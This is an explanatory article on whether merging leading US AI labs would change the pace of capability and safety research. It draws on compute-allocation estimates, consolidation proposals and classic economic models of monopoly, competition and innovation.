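# Would merging the leading US AI labs speed up or slow down innovation and safety research?

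## What does it mean to merge rival AI labs, and what would change?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier labs are the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some proposals would combine such rivals into a merged developer, meaning one organisation that holds the staff, computing power and models of labs that used to compete, whoever owns it. These proposals raise an old question in economics, whether firms innovate more with or without rivals, and a newer one, whether a single developer would devote more of its effort to making its models safe.

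### What a frontier lab does with its compute

A frontier lab trains AI models and sells access to them. Its scarce input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run the models. A chip can't train the next model while it is running a finished one for a customer, so a lab has to divide its compute among three main uses. The first is running finished models for paying customers. The second is capability research, which makes models able to do more by training stronger ones and trying better methods. The third is safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm and includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), testing and monitoring.

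*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. That split is an assumption, and data on how real labs divide their compute are patchy. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, with more going to research in 2024. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

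"Research" here covers much more than training the models released to the public. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their research compute budgets on work other than the final training runs of released models. If rival labs are paying for the same experiments, most of the duplication would be in that other work.

Anthropic estimated that safety research took only about 6 percent of its research compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported. If that week was typical, and if research takes roughly 70 percent of the total, safety gets about 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute. The share depends on what counts as safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that outside auditors check how labs use their compute,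 and they would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even when it also helps safety. A lab that counted such work as safety research would report a higher share.

### Four forms of consolidation

In a commercial merger, one company buys another or the two combine under one board. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that the board had approached Anthropic about a merger, but the two companies did not merge.

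A government-run project would put frontier development under one state's direction. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. But a public project need not replace the private labs. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, summarises a working paper in which Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed and runs alongside private competitors. Although both ideas are called public AI projects, this one would add a developer to the race rather than merge the existing ones.

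In a consortium of allied states, several governments would share control. The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It is modelled on Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The consortium would hire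 one or more companies to do the development, and the plan names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. The labs could therefore remain companies but lose the right to decide what to train.

In a joint venture, the labs pool some of their work, such as security or testing for dangerous capabilities, and compete on the rest. A self-regulatory body is a looser arrangement that sets rules for its members and leaves their research separate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the rivals' plans for one like the body that oversees US brokers.

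| Form | Who decides what to train | What the labs pool | Whose aims count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial merger | One company board | Everything | Shareholders, plus any duty in the company's charter |
| Government-run project | One government | Frontier development, perhaps the whole business | That government |
| Consortium of allied states | Member governments, by weighted vote | All frontier training in the member states | Member governments and other investors |
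| Joint venture | Each lab, outside the shared work | Only the work the partners name | Each parent company |

Ownership can also change while the number of labs stays the same. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman has suggested each leading lab give 5 percent of its shares to US sovereign funds. That would give the state a financial interest in every lab while the labs kept competing with each other.

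### The reasons people give

Many people who work at the labs think that rivalry makes them hurry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, and did not ask for a merger. But the pressure they describe makes merging attractive, because a single developer with no close rival might be able to slow down when competing labs can't. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion about competitive pressure with a formal model, and UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

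Some people also favor a merger because they want the United States to reach AGI before China and think that running several smaller American projects wastes its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, but still considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot. Pooling would also spread costs. Under the Forethought plan, governments would share the cost of training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

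Merging the labs could also affect security. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and could draw on the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and the note does not settle which effect is larger.

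These reasons don't fit together well, because people who want to end a race hope a merger will slow capability research, while people who want to beat China hope it will speed it up. The consortium plan is meant to do both in sequence, first building a decisive lead with larger training runs and then using the monopoly to pause at dangerous points. The 2024 note lists reasons why a pooled project might or might not move faster.

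The main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. A single project would have no western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and it would be under less pressure to offer its best systems to everyone else. Forethought concluded in 2024 that it was very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but its best guess was "probably net bad" because of concentrated power. Its 2026 plan tentatively favours a multi-country project over the feasible alternatives. That plan reflects the same concern, since it spreads control over several governments largely to reduce the risk of dictatorship.

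### Rate and direction

"Would a merger speed up innovation?" combines a question about the rate of innovation with one about its direction. The rate is how fast the technology advances. The direction is what kind of advance researchers pursue, and the distinction that matters here is between capability and safety.

Suppose two labs each have 100 units of research compute and give 6 of them to safety, about Anthropic's reported share. Together they devote 188 units to capability research and 12 to safety. They merge, and the merged developer, facing no close rival, moves half of the combined research compute to serving customers and splits the remaining 100 units into 80 for capability and 20 for safety. Capability research now gets less compute than the 94 units each lab gave it before, so the frontier advances more slowly even if the two labs had been completely duplicating each other's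 work. In Gan's scenario, the pace of progress rises with the square root of capability research compute, other things equal, so the merged developer would advance about 8 percent more slowly than each lab did. Safety research gets two thirds more compute than the two labs gave it together, and its share of research compute rises from 6 to 20 percent.

Merging does not by itself determine how much compute goes to research or what share of that goes to safety. The merged developer could instead keep all 200 units in research and let the safety share drop to 3 percent because it no longer has a rival to compare itself with. Capability research would then have 194 units in one pool, and safety research would have lost half its compute.

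Much of the economics of innovation deals only with how fast technology advances. Gan points out that a recent growth model of dangerous technology treats technology as one-dimensional and studies its speed, whereas dividing compute between safety and capability research is a choice of direction. Speed and direction still affect each other. When capability research slows, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, even if they get no additional compute.

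### What a merger changes

In economics, market structure means how many firms there are, how large and how similar they are, and how easily others can enter. A merger immediately reduces the number of firms but doesn't directly change how easily others can enter. A merged developer that expects a new rival soon may therefore behave much as the separate labs did.

Merging labs leaves fewer independent decision-makers. When several labs race, restraint can fail as soon as one of them abandons it. A merged developer can slow down without needing rivals to agree, but if it makes a bad decision, there is no competitor at the frontier to take a different course.

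A merger also enlarges the pool of resources, which changes how much a discovery is worth to the lab that pays for it. Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep. Some of the rest is spillover, the benefit to others who did not pay for the research, as when one lab publishes a testing method and its rivals adopt it. Business stealing is the part of an innovator's gain that is taken from rivals rather than newly created. For example, when a lab releases a better model, some of its new revenue comes from customers who switched from rivals.

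A merger discourages investment that pays off through business stealing and encourages investment whose benefits spill over between the merging labs. Suppose again that there are two labs, and that a model upgrade costs $50 million and would earn the lab that builds it $80 million, including $50 million from the other lab's customers. A separate lab would build the upgrade. A merged developer would not, because it already has those customers and would gain only $30 million. Now suppose a safety method also costs $50 million and would save each lab $30 million in accidents and repairs. Neither lab would pay for it alone if the other could copy it for free, but a merged developer would because it would save $60 million. These figures are invented, and a merger could also have the opposite effects on capability and safety work, since capability results spill over too and a lab can win customers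 by being safer.

Accidents raise a similar problem of who bears the loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the danger each lab's research poses to the others. Suppose three labs are worth $300 billion each, and one chooses a training run that adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would destroy all three. That lab bears an expected loss of $3 billion, and its rivals bear $6 billion between them. A merged developer would count the whole $9 billion, so it has more reason to be careful. It would still leave out the harm to everyone who owns no part of it, which in a catastrophe would be nearly all of the harm.

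The owner's aims may matter as much as any of this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. A buyer might keep or drop those arrangements. A government would have its own aims, including military ones, and the members of a consortium would have to bargain over theirs. Economists have studied a simpler kind of owner the longest, a profit-seeking firm with no rivals left.

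## Does a monopolist have more or less reason to innovate than a competitor?

A monopolist has money for research and a large business in which to use the results, but a new invention would partly replace profits it already earns. Economists have argued since the 1940s about which matters more, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether anyone else could invent first.

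### Schumpeter's case for large firms

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter objected to judging big businesses by their prices at a single moment. He cared about competition from new products and new production methods, which threatens a firm's existence and not just its profit margin. He called this process creative destruction. He traced the goods that had improved most to "the large concerns" rather than to small competitive firms.

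Schumpeter gave several reasons why a monopolist might innovate more than a competitor. A monopolist usually finds it easier to raise funds, and it can reinvest its high profits. Combining firms may also put the best managers in charge of more of the industry. Most importantly, a large firm can expect to keep its returns for a while. Long-term investment is risky in a fast-changing industry, so a firm may not invest unless patents, secrecy, long contracts or high capital requirements will hold off imitators. Schumpeter compared these restrictions to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster. He thought most economic progress was incompatible with perfect competition, because anyone could copy a new method at once.

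One of Schumpeter's examples was the Aluminum Company of America, which most economists of the time called a monopoly. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of its basic product fell by about 88 percent and its output rose from 30 to 103,400 metric tons. Its patent protection ended in 1909. The example shows that a single seller can keep improving for decades, but with no competitive aluminium industry for comparison, we can't tell whether several sellers would have done worse.

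Schumpeter did not think every monopoly helps innovation. He accepted that a cartel covering the whole economy might "sabotage all progress", and he thought lasting monopolies were very rare unless a public authority protected them. In his view, most apparent monopolists, including most of the large firms he admired, had to keep improving because a newcomer might replace them. He wrote that this kind of competition "disciplines before it attacks".

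His point about money has weakened since 1942. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, observes that small firms can now raise research money from venture capitalists and other investors. Among the frontier labs, for example, Anthropic runs up very large compute bills as an independent company. A merged lab might still be able to pay for much larger training runs, like those in Forethought's consortium plan.

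### Arrow's comparison

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached the opposite conclusion by asking how much an invention is worth to its inventor. His monopolist is the only seller and the only firm able to invent. In his competitive case, many firms sell the same product at cost, and an inventor charges them a royalty for using the new method. He set aside the risk that they would copy it without paying.

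Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units customers buy, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by selling 20 units at a price of 80, which earns it 400. An invention then cuts the unit cost to 40. The monopolist now sells 30 units at 70 and earns 900, so the invention is worth 500 to it.

In the competitive market, the price starts at 60 and customers buy 40 units. The inventor can charge a royalty of up to 20 a unit, because the firms would go back to the old method if it were any higher. The price stays at 60, and the inventor earns 20 on each of 40 units, or 800. If the research cost 600, the inventor would go ahead and the monopolist would not.

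The monopolist ends up with more profit than the inventor, 900 against 800, but it was already earning 400, so it gains only 500. Economists use Jean Tirole's term for this, the replacement effect, because the innovation partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Arrow proved that, under his assumptions, a competitive inventor gains more than a monopolist from any cost-cutting invention. The monopolist's gain is always less than the cost saving on the units it sells afterwards, here 20 × 30 = 600, and the competitive inventor collects the saving on more units.

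Society could gain more from the invention than either of them. If every firm could use it free, the price would fall to 40. Customers would save 20 on each of the 40 units they already bought, or 800, and would buy 20 more units worth a total of 200 more than they cost to make. The full gain is 1,000, so even the competitive inventor has too little reason to do research. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies that don't depend on profit should pay for some of it.

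The size of the invention also matters. Arrow called a cost reduction drastic when even a monopolist using the new method would charge less than the old method costs. In this example, a reduction is drastic if it brings the unit cost below 20. The inventor can then ignore the old method, because no one using that method can match the price without losing money. The table gives the value of three inventions. Its last column assumes that a rival will get the invention if the monopolist doesn't, a case that Arrow left out.

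| Unit cost falls from 60 to | Gain to society from free use | Gain to an inventor in a competitive market | Gain to a monopolist that no one can challenge | Gain to a monopolist that would otherwise lose its market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 400 | 225 | 625 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 900 |
| 10 (drastic) | 3,250 | 2,025 | 1,625 | 2,025 |

As inventions get larger, the unchallenged monopolist's gain rises from 56 percent of the competitive inventor's for the smallest invention in the table to 80 percent for the drastic one. The replacement effect therefore matters most for modest improvements. Large inventions have a different problem because the competitive inventor captures a smaller share of their value to society, 62 percent for the drastic invention compared with 89 percent for the smallest.

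Schumpeter had already answered a similar-sounding objection from critics, who said that big firms would suppress new methods to protect the value of their existing plant. He replied that a sensible manager ignores money already spent and compares future incomes. Arrow's monopolist does this. It would use the invention if given it, because 900 is more than 400, but it would not pay more than 500 to discover it.

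### When others can copy

The competitive inventor's advantage depends on collecting the royalties. Arrow allowed that a monopolist might keep a larger share of an invention's value, which Schumpeter had in mind as appropriability, but he saw no other reason why monopoly could give the stronger incentive. In the example, the competitive inventor would earn less than the monopolist's 500 if it could collect less than 62.5 percent of the 800.

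*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the theory and evidence, distinguishes the models mainly by whether inventors have exclusive rights to their inventions. Competition generally gives inventors more reason to innovate when they have those rights, and less when others can freely use or rediscover the same thing. AI labs are somewhere in between. They keep their best models' weights secret, but researchers who change employers take ideas with them, which Arrow had already identified as one way that information spreads.

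Arrow's proof also covers only cheaper ways of making the same product, and a new AI model is usually a better product. Gilbert describes economic models in which a monopolist gains more from a new product than a newcomer would, because it can sell the new version to customers who will pay more and the old one to everybody else. But Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, find that a monopolist that no one can challenge can have the stronger incentive to innovate when the new product suits different tastes, but not when it is simply of higher quality. A more capable AI model is closer to the higher-quality case, although customers also choose models for their speed and style.

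### Adding a challenger

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that only the monopolist can invent. In their model, a monopolist and an outsider both want the patent on a new technology, and whichever spends more on research is certain to get it. Suppose the patent covers the method that cuts costs from 60 to 40. If the outsider wins, it can set its price just below the monopolist's cost of 60 and take the whole market, earning 800 while the monopolist earns nothing. If the monopolist wins, it earns 900.

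The invention is now worth 900 to the incumbent and 800 to the outsider, so the incumbent outbids the outsider. This is preemption, in which an incumbent innovates first to keep a rival from doing so. The incumbent can pay more because a monopolist with the new method earns more than the two firms would earn together if one used the old method and the other used the new one. The incumbent would still value the invention more if price competition were less fierce. If both firms stayed in the market and chose how much to produce, the invention would be worth about 856 to the incumbent and 711 to the outsider.

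The challenger restores the incentive to invent that a secure monopoly takes away, so we can't conclude that monopoly speeds up invention. The incumbent only has to spend slightly more than 800 to win, which is about what an inventor in a competitive market would have been willing to pay. Some of the incumbent's spending also goes toward protecting its existing profits rather than improving anything. For the smallest invention in the table, the threatened monopolist would pay up to 625, including 400 to keep the profits it already has, for something worth at most 450 to society.

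The result also assumes that the monopolist has no competitor using the old technology and that the outsider has no other way into the market. According to Gilbert, John Vickers showed in 1985 that the ranking can reverse in an industry with several incumbents if the improvement is small enough. Each incumbent would pay to keep the newcomer out, but has only part of the industry's profit to protect. Merging the incumbents would give one firm all of that profit to protect, and so a stronger reason to preempt the newcomer.

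Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that firms can sell patents. If they can, an outsider that is better at research always wins the race to invent, then makes a deal with the incumbent or buys its patent, so one firm still ends up with the market. Such a deal is hard to imagine between an American developer and a Chinese lab because both governments treat AI as a strategic technology, so Salant's objection has less force there.

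### When no one knows who will succeed

A lab can spend more than its rivals and still come second, and Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model allows for this by making the date of discovery random. Spending more raises a firm's chance of success at each moment. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until some firm succeeds, so it gains something from delay, while the challenger earns nothing as it waits. Reinganum proved that when the innovation is drastic, the incumbent invests less than the challenger, in line with Arrow's argument.

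A rough calculation connects the three results. Let *p* be the chance that a rival will invent the method if the incumbent doesn't. If the incumbent fails to invent, it keeps its old profit of 400 with probability 1 − *p*. The invention that cuts costs to 40 is therefore worth

900 − 400(1 − *p*) = 500 + 400*p*

to the incumbent. With no rival able to invent, *p* is 0 and the value is Arrow's 500. With a rival certain to invent, *p* is 1 and the value is Gilbert and Newbery's 900. The incumbent values the invention more than the outsider does only if *p* is above 75 percent. For the drastic invention, its value is 1,625 + 400*p*, which never exceeds the outsider's 2,025. The calculation leaves out timing and the way each firm adjusts its spending to the other's, both of which are in Reinganum's model.

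In 1985 Reinganum extended the model to many challengers and a series of drastic innovations, each of which wipes out the profits from the one before. In this version, the current leader invests less than any single challenger, so leadership tends to change hands. But Gilbert notes that preemption can still occur when the innovation isn't drastic and the old technology is a close substitute for the new one. He says it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the challenger's rate.

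Reinganum's firms also learn nothing from failed research, since their chance of success depends only on current spending. AI labs carry methods, data and experience from one model to the next, so a lab can build up a lead. In some models with no uncertainty, according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny lead lets the firm in front behave like a monopolist and still keep its rival from winning. Gilbert compares this to a sailing race in which the leading boat only has to stop the others from passing. He also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader relies on its accumulated knowledge and spends less while the follower works harder to catch up. In both cases, a close rival may speed up the leader less than Gilbert and Newbery's auction suggests.

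### Combining the two arguments

Shapiro argues that Arrow and Schumpeter were both right and that three principles capture what they had in common. The first, contestability, is that firms innovate more when a better product would win or protect profitable sales. The second, appropriability, is that firms innovate more when they can keep more of the value they create. The third, synergies, is that combining complementary assets can make a firm better at innovating, as might happen if a lab with spare compute merged with one that had better training methods.

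He breaks a firm's gain from innovating, ΔΠ, into three parts:

ΔΠ = X₀ΔM + M₀ΔX + ΔMΔX

Here X₀ is the number of units the firm would sell if it did not innovate, and M₀ is its profit on each one. ΔX and ΔM are the increases that innovation brings. Arrow's monopolist would sell 20 units at a margin of 20 without the invention and 30 units at a margin of 30 with it, so its gain is 200 + 200 + 100 = 500. The competitive inventor starts with no sales and no margin, so its entire gain of 800 comes from the last term.

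The starting point in this formula is what the firm would earn if it failed to innovate and its rivals carried on, not what it earns today. A monopolist whose customers would then leave has a low starting point and a lot to gain from innovating, even if its current profits are high. Arrow can therefore rank the same monopolist differently from Gilbert and Newbery, and both rankings can be correct, because they assume different starting points.

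A merger between close rivals makes sales less contestable. Shapiro measures this loss with the innovation diversion ratio, the share of a new product's extra profit that comes at the merger partner's expense. For the model upgrade in the earlier example, the ratio is 62.5 percent. When very few firms are direct research rivals, Shapiro would presume that a merger between two of them slows innovation, unless good evidence shows it would increase appropriability or create synergies. He calls his overall thesis a hypothesis, and he has worked in antitrust enforcement.

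Gilbert's survey found moderate support for the idea that large businesses profit more from process innovations, because they can apply a saving to more output. It found little evidence that monopoly encourages new products, and some evidence that competition does. Shapiro cites many studies in which competitive pressure made firms more productive, but part of that gain comes from badly run firms closing or copying better ones, neither of which improves on the best existing methods. Other studies suggest that innovation is highest at an intermediate level of competition.

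Whinston (2012), in *Comment on "Competition and Innovation"*, agrees with Shapiro and explains the dispute between Arrow and Schumpeter more simply. Arrow focused on competition before an innovation, which lowers the profits a firm earns without innovating, while Schumpeter focused on competition afterwards, which lowers the reward for innovating. Many later models change both kinds of competition at once, which is partly why their results are mixed.

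To assess a merger, Whinston would first weigh business stealing against spillovers between the merging firms. AI research involves both, so this test is inconclusive without some measure of each effect's size. He would then ask how outside rivals respond. If the merged firm cuts its research, rivals might cut theirs too or increase it, though he expects that any increase would not usually make up the whole difference.

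He also reports a simulation by Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire of an industry with three or four active firms on average, roughly the number of leading American labs. Merging all of them, together with every potential entrant, cut consumers' gains from 301 to 115 and raised industry profit from 70 to 218. The rate of innovation fell dramatically. In the model, however, one firm's research can only hurt the others, which makes that result more likely. Merged American labs would also still face foreign competitors, while the merged firm in the simulation faced none.

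### Which case fits a merged AI developer?

Arrow counts an industry as closer to competition than to monopoly if other firms can enter with their own innovations, even if only one firm is in it for now. With Chinese labs close behind the frontier, a merged American developer would therefore not be a monopolist in his sense. In the rough calculation above, *p* would be high, and the developer would have a strong reason to stay ahead.

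The foreign lab would also have to be able to take customers from the merged developer. Suppose American companies and government agencies refused to buy Chinese models, so the merged developer kept 200 of its old profit of 400 even if a rival invented the better method first. The invention would then be worth at most 700 to the merged developer, instead of 900. A foreign lab can be technically close and still put little commercial pressure on a developer whose main customers won't switch.

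Governments could also make the merged developer more secure from competition. For example, the ban on outside training runs in Forethought's consortium plan would remove domestic challengers. If chip controls or a treaty held back everyone else, the merged developer would be close to Arrow's monopolist, with the public protection that Schumpeter thought a lasting monopoly usually needed. The replacement effect would then slow capability research, which some supporters of a merger would welcome. It would probably slow routine improvements more than a leap to AGI, because the profits from AGI would be very large compared with those they replaced.

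A government-run developer might also have military reasons to stay ahead of a foreign rival, but those reasons don't necessarily motivate the people doing the research. In a comment printed with Arrow's chapter, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation described how the American military bought new aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense and the Army Air Corps tested them against each other. By the time Hitch wrote, during the arms race with the Soviet Union, the Air Force usually chose one company based on its drawings and paid its development costs. Hitch thought that patriotism and reputation might still lead the company to assign its best team, but that "the powerful incentive of competition" was gone.

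## Does innovation peak at a middling level of competition?

Arrow and Schumpeter may both be right, but about different industries. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) combines their arguments in one model and tests it on British companies. It finds that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who both worked on the paper, shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, and people with opposite views on mergers draw on their work. But the curve relates innovation to how hard existing firms compete, not to how many firms there are, so it is much less useful for judging a merger of AI labs than it first appears.

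### The model

Each industry in the model has two firms. Customers spend a fixed total, set to 1, on the industry's product and buy from whichever firm is cheaper. Firms do research to cut their costs, and each innovation moves a firm one step forward. The firms are either level ("neck-and-neck") or one step apart. The gap never exceeds one step because whenever the leader innovates, the firm behind (the laggard) automatically learns the leader's previous method. A leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none.

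When one firm leads, it charges a price equal to the laggard's cost and takes all the customers, so the laggard earns nothing. If each step halves costs, the leader's profit, π₁, is half of what customers spend, or 0.5. When the firms are level, their profits depend on how hard they compete. They earn zero if they undercut each other until the price equals their cost, and 0.25 each if they collude perfectly and split what a leader would earn. Each level firm earns (1 − Δ)π₁, where Δ is the model's measure of competition and runs from 0.5 for perfect collusion to 1 for all-out price competition.

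A level firm that pulls ahead therefore raises its profit by Δπ₁, and a laggard that catches up raises its profit by (1 − Δ)π₁. The two gains always add up to π₁, so stronger competition increases the reward for getting ahead and reduces the reward for catching up by the same amount. Level firms respond by doing more research, which is called the escape-competition effect. This is related to Arrow's replacement effect, since competition shrinks the profit that an innovation would replace. Laggards do less research because they gain less by catching up, which the 2005 paper calls the Schumpeterian effect.

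To work out the amounts, let *n* be a firm's research intensity, meaning the chance per unit of time that its research succeeds. Research costs *n*²/2, so each extra bit costs more than the last. A laggard also has a chance *h* of catching up by copying, even if it spends nothing. Each firm adds research until the cost of a little more equals the value of the step it is trying to make. Ignoring interest, each level firm chooses

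n₀ = −h + √(h² + 2Δπ₁)

and a laggard chooses

n₋₁ = −(h + n₀) + √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁)

As competition (Δ) rises, firms that are level with each other do more research (n₀) and laggards do less (n₋₁). When Δ is 1, drawing level earns a laggard nothing at first, but it still does some research because it has to draw level before it can lead.

Total innovation, averaged over many industries or over a long time in one industry, is

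I = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

The two firms go through a cycle. They stay level for 1/(2n₀) on average before one pulls ahead, and the laggard then takes 1/(n₋₁ + h) on average to catch up. Each cycle contains two innovations, so total innovation is 2 divided by the cycle's average length. The table shows the results for a leader's profit of 0.5 and a copying rate of 0.3.

| Competition, Δ | Research by each level firm, n₀ | Laggard's rate of catching up, n₋₁ + h | Average wait for a lead | Average wait for the laggard to catch up | Total innovation, I |
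|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.676 | 1.07 | 1.48 | 0.785 |
| 0.7 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.85 | 1.64 | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.538 | 0.67 | 1.86 | 0.790 |

Innovation is fastest when competition is at about 0.725. When competition rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the first wait shortens by 0.22 and the second lengthens by 0.16, so innovation speeds up. When it rises from 0.7 to 1, the first wait shortens by only 0.18 and the second lengthens by 0.22, so innovation slows down.

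The share of industries that are level at any given time falls from 42 percent under perfect collusion to 27 percent under all-out price competition. Competition encourages research in these industries. In the rest, any progress depends on the laggard, which competition discourages from doing research.

Half of the innovations in this total are laggards' catch-up steps, which don't advance the frontier. The frontier moves forward once in each cycle, so its speed is half the total and peaks at the same level of competition. In this example, innovation at the peak is only about 2 percent faster than at either end of the curve.

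Innovation doesn't always peak at a middling level of competition. With the leader's profit still at 0.5, innovation rises steadily with competition if the copying rate is above about 0.47, and falls steadily if the rate is below about 0.14. Easy copying keeps firms level, so the escape-competition effect applies in more industries. That result is specific to this model. Schmutzler's *The Relation Between Competition and Innovation* uses a more general two-stage model and finds that competition is less likely to raise research spending when a firm's results spill over strongly to its rivals.

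### The British data

To test the model, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues matched US patent records to the accounts of firms listed on the London Stock Exchange. The data covered 311 firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994 and gave 354 observations, each for one industry in one year. They measured innovation by the average number of patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, after deducting an estimated cost of capital from profits. A score of 1 means firms make no profit beyond that cost, and 0.9 means a margin of 10 percent.

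In the preferred estimates, innovation peaks at a score of about 0.947, or a margin of just over 5 percent. The median score was 0.95, so the data cover both sides of the curve. The estimated effect is also much larger than in the worked example. Compared with the peak, an industry would produce about 70 percent fewer citation-weighted patents at a margin of 13 percent, the highest in the data, and about 31 percent fewer at a margin of 1 percent.

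Innovation could also affect competition, because a successful innovator may drive out its rivals. The researchers therefore used government policies that changed competition in different industries at different times. These included the privatisation of British steel in 1987, an intervention by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission in brewing in 1986, and the European single market, which opened some industries to imports much more than others. The curve barely changed when they used these policies and adjusted for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year. This is better evidence than a plain correlation, though privatisation also changes a company's owners and aims, and either could affect how much it patents.

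Two other predictions of the model fit the data. In more competitive industries, the average firm was further behind the most productive one, as expected if competition encourages firms to pull ahead and discourages those behind. The curve was also higher and steeper in industries where firms were closer together in productivity. A test with research spending instead of patents gave the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

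### How well has the curve held up?

Gelman had some doubts about the statistics in the 2005 paper and reanalyzed its data in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025). The paper had fitted a quadratic curve, which has to turn down somewhere if it flattens out. Gelman instead used two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, so that the second line could slope up, stay flat or slope down, and found that it sloped down. In a later write-up for the *Journal of Robustness Reports*, Gelman put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99 percent.

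That figure depends on assuming the curve has the same shape in every industry. The data are too sparse to fit a separate curve for each one, and Gelman saw no inverted U in the plots of individual industries. Few observations came from highly competitive industries, so the downward slope depends heavily on patents in a couple of them. Patents may also be a poor guide to innovation. Furniture makers, for example, had a surprisingly large number of patents. Gelman concluded that the pattern in the data was real but not good evidence about competition and innovation in general.

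*Competition and Innovation* (Boldrin, Correa, Levine and colleagues, 2011) examined the same British data and found that patent citations simply rose with competition. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, a review by Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), describes related work by Correa that splits the data at 1982, when the United States set up a special court for patent appeals. Patenting rose with competition before 1982 but had no relationship with it afterwards. If that is right, the inverted U might come from mixing two periods with different patent rules.

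The American evidence is even less settled. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition from abroad and found that patenting by publicly traded US manufacturers fell slightly as competition rose. Hashmi modified the model to explain the difference from Britain, arguing that British firms were technologically closer to each other than American firms were.

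But Hashmi's 2011 draft, which used other measures of foreign competition, had found that patenting rose with competition. Hashmi suggested that the result differed from Britain's because American firms were technologically closer to each other. The draft covered 7,789 firms in 116 industries, far more than the British study, so a larger sample doesn't seem enough to settle the question. The average American industry in the draft had a competition score of 0.76, lower than any industry in the British data. If the scores are comparable, the two studies mostly cover different parts of the curve.

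In *Competition & Innovation*, Correa and Ornaghi (2014) also studied US manufacturing, over more than two decades, and found faster technological progress in more competitive industries. This was true whether they measured progress by patents or by productivity growth, so the result is less likely to reflect only patenting habits.

Griffith and Van Reenen are not neutral reviewers, since Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper and both have long worked on this question. They cite support for the inverted U from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and contrary results from Sweden, Japan and Spain. In the Spanish study, innovation rose with competition, perhaps because the risk of bankruptcy gives lagging firms a reason to innovate that the original model leaves out. They think the curve has "held up reasonably well", but that the overall relationship is more often positive than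 negative. The rising part of the curve therefore has better support than the falling part.

### Testing the model in a laboratory

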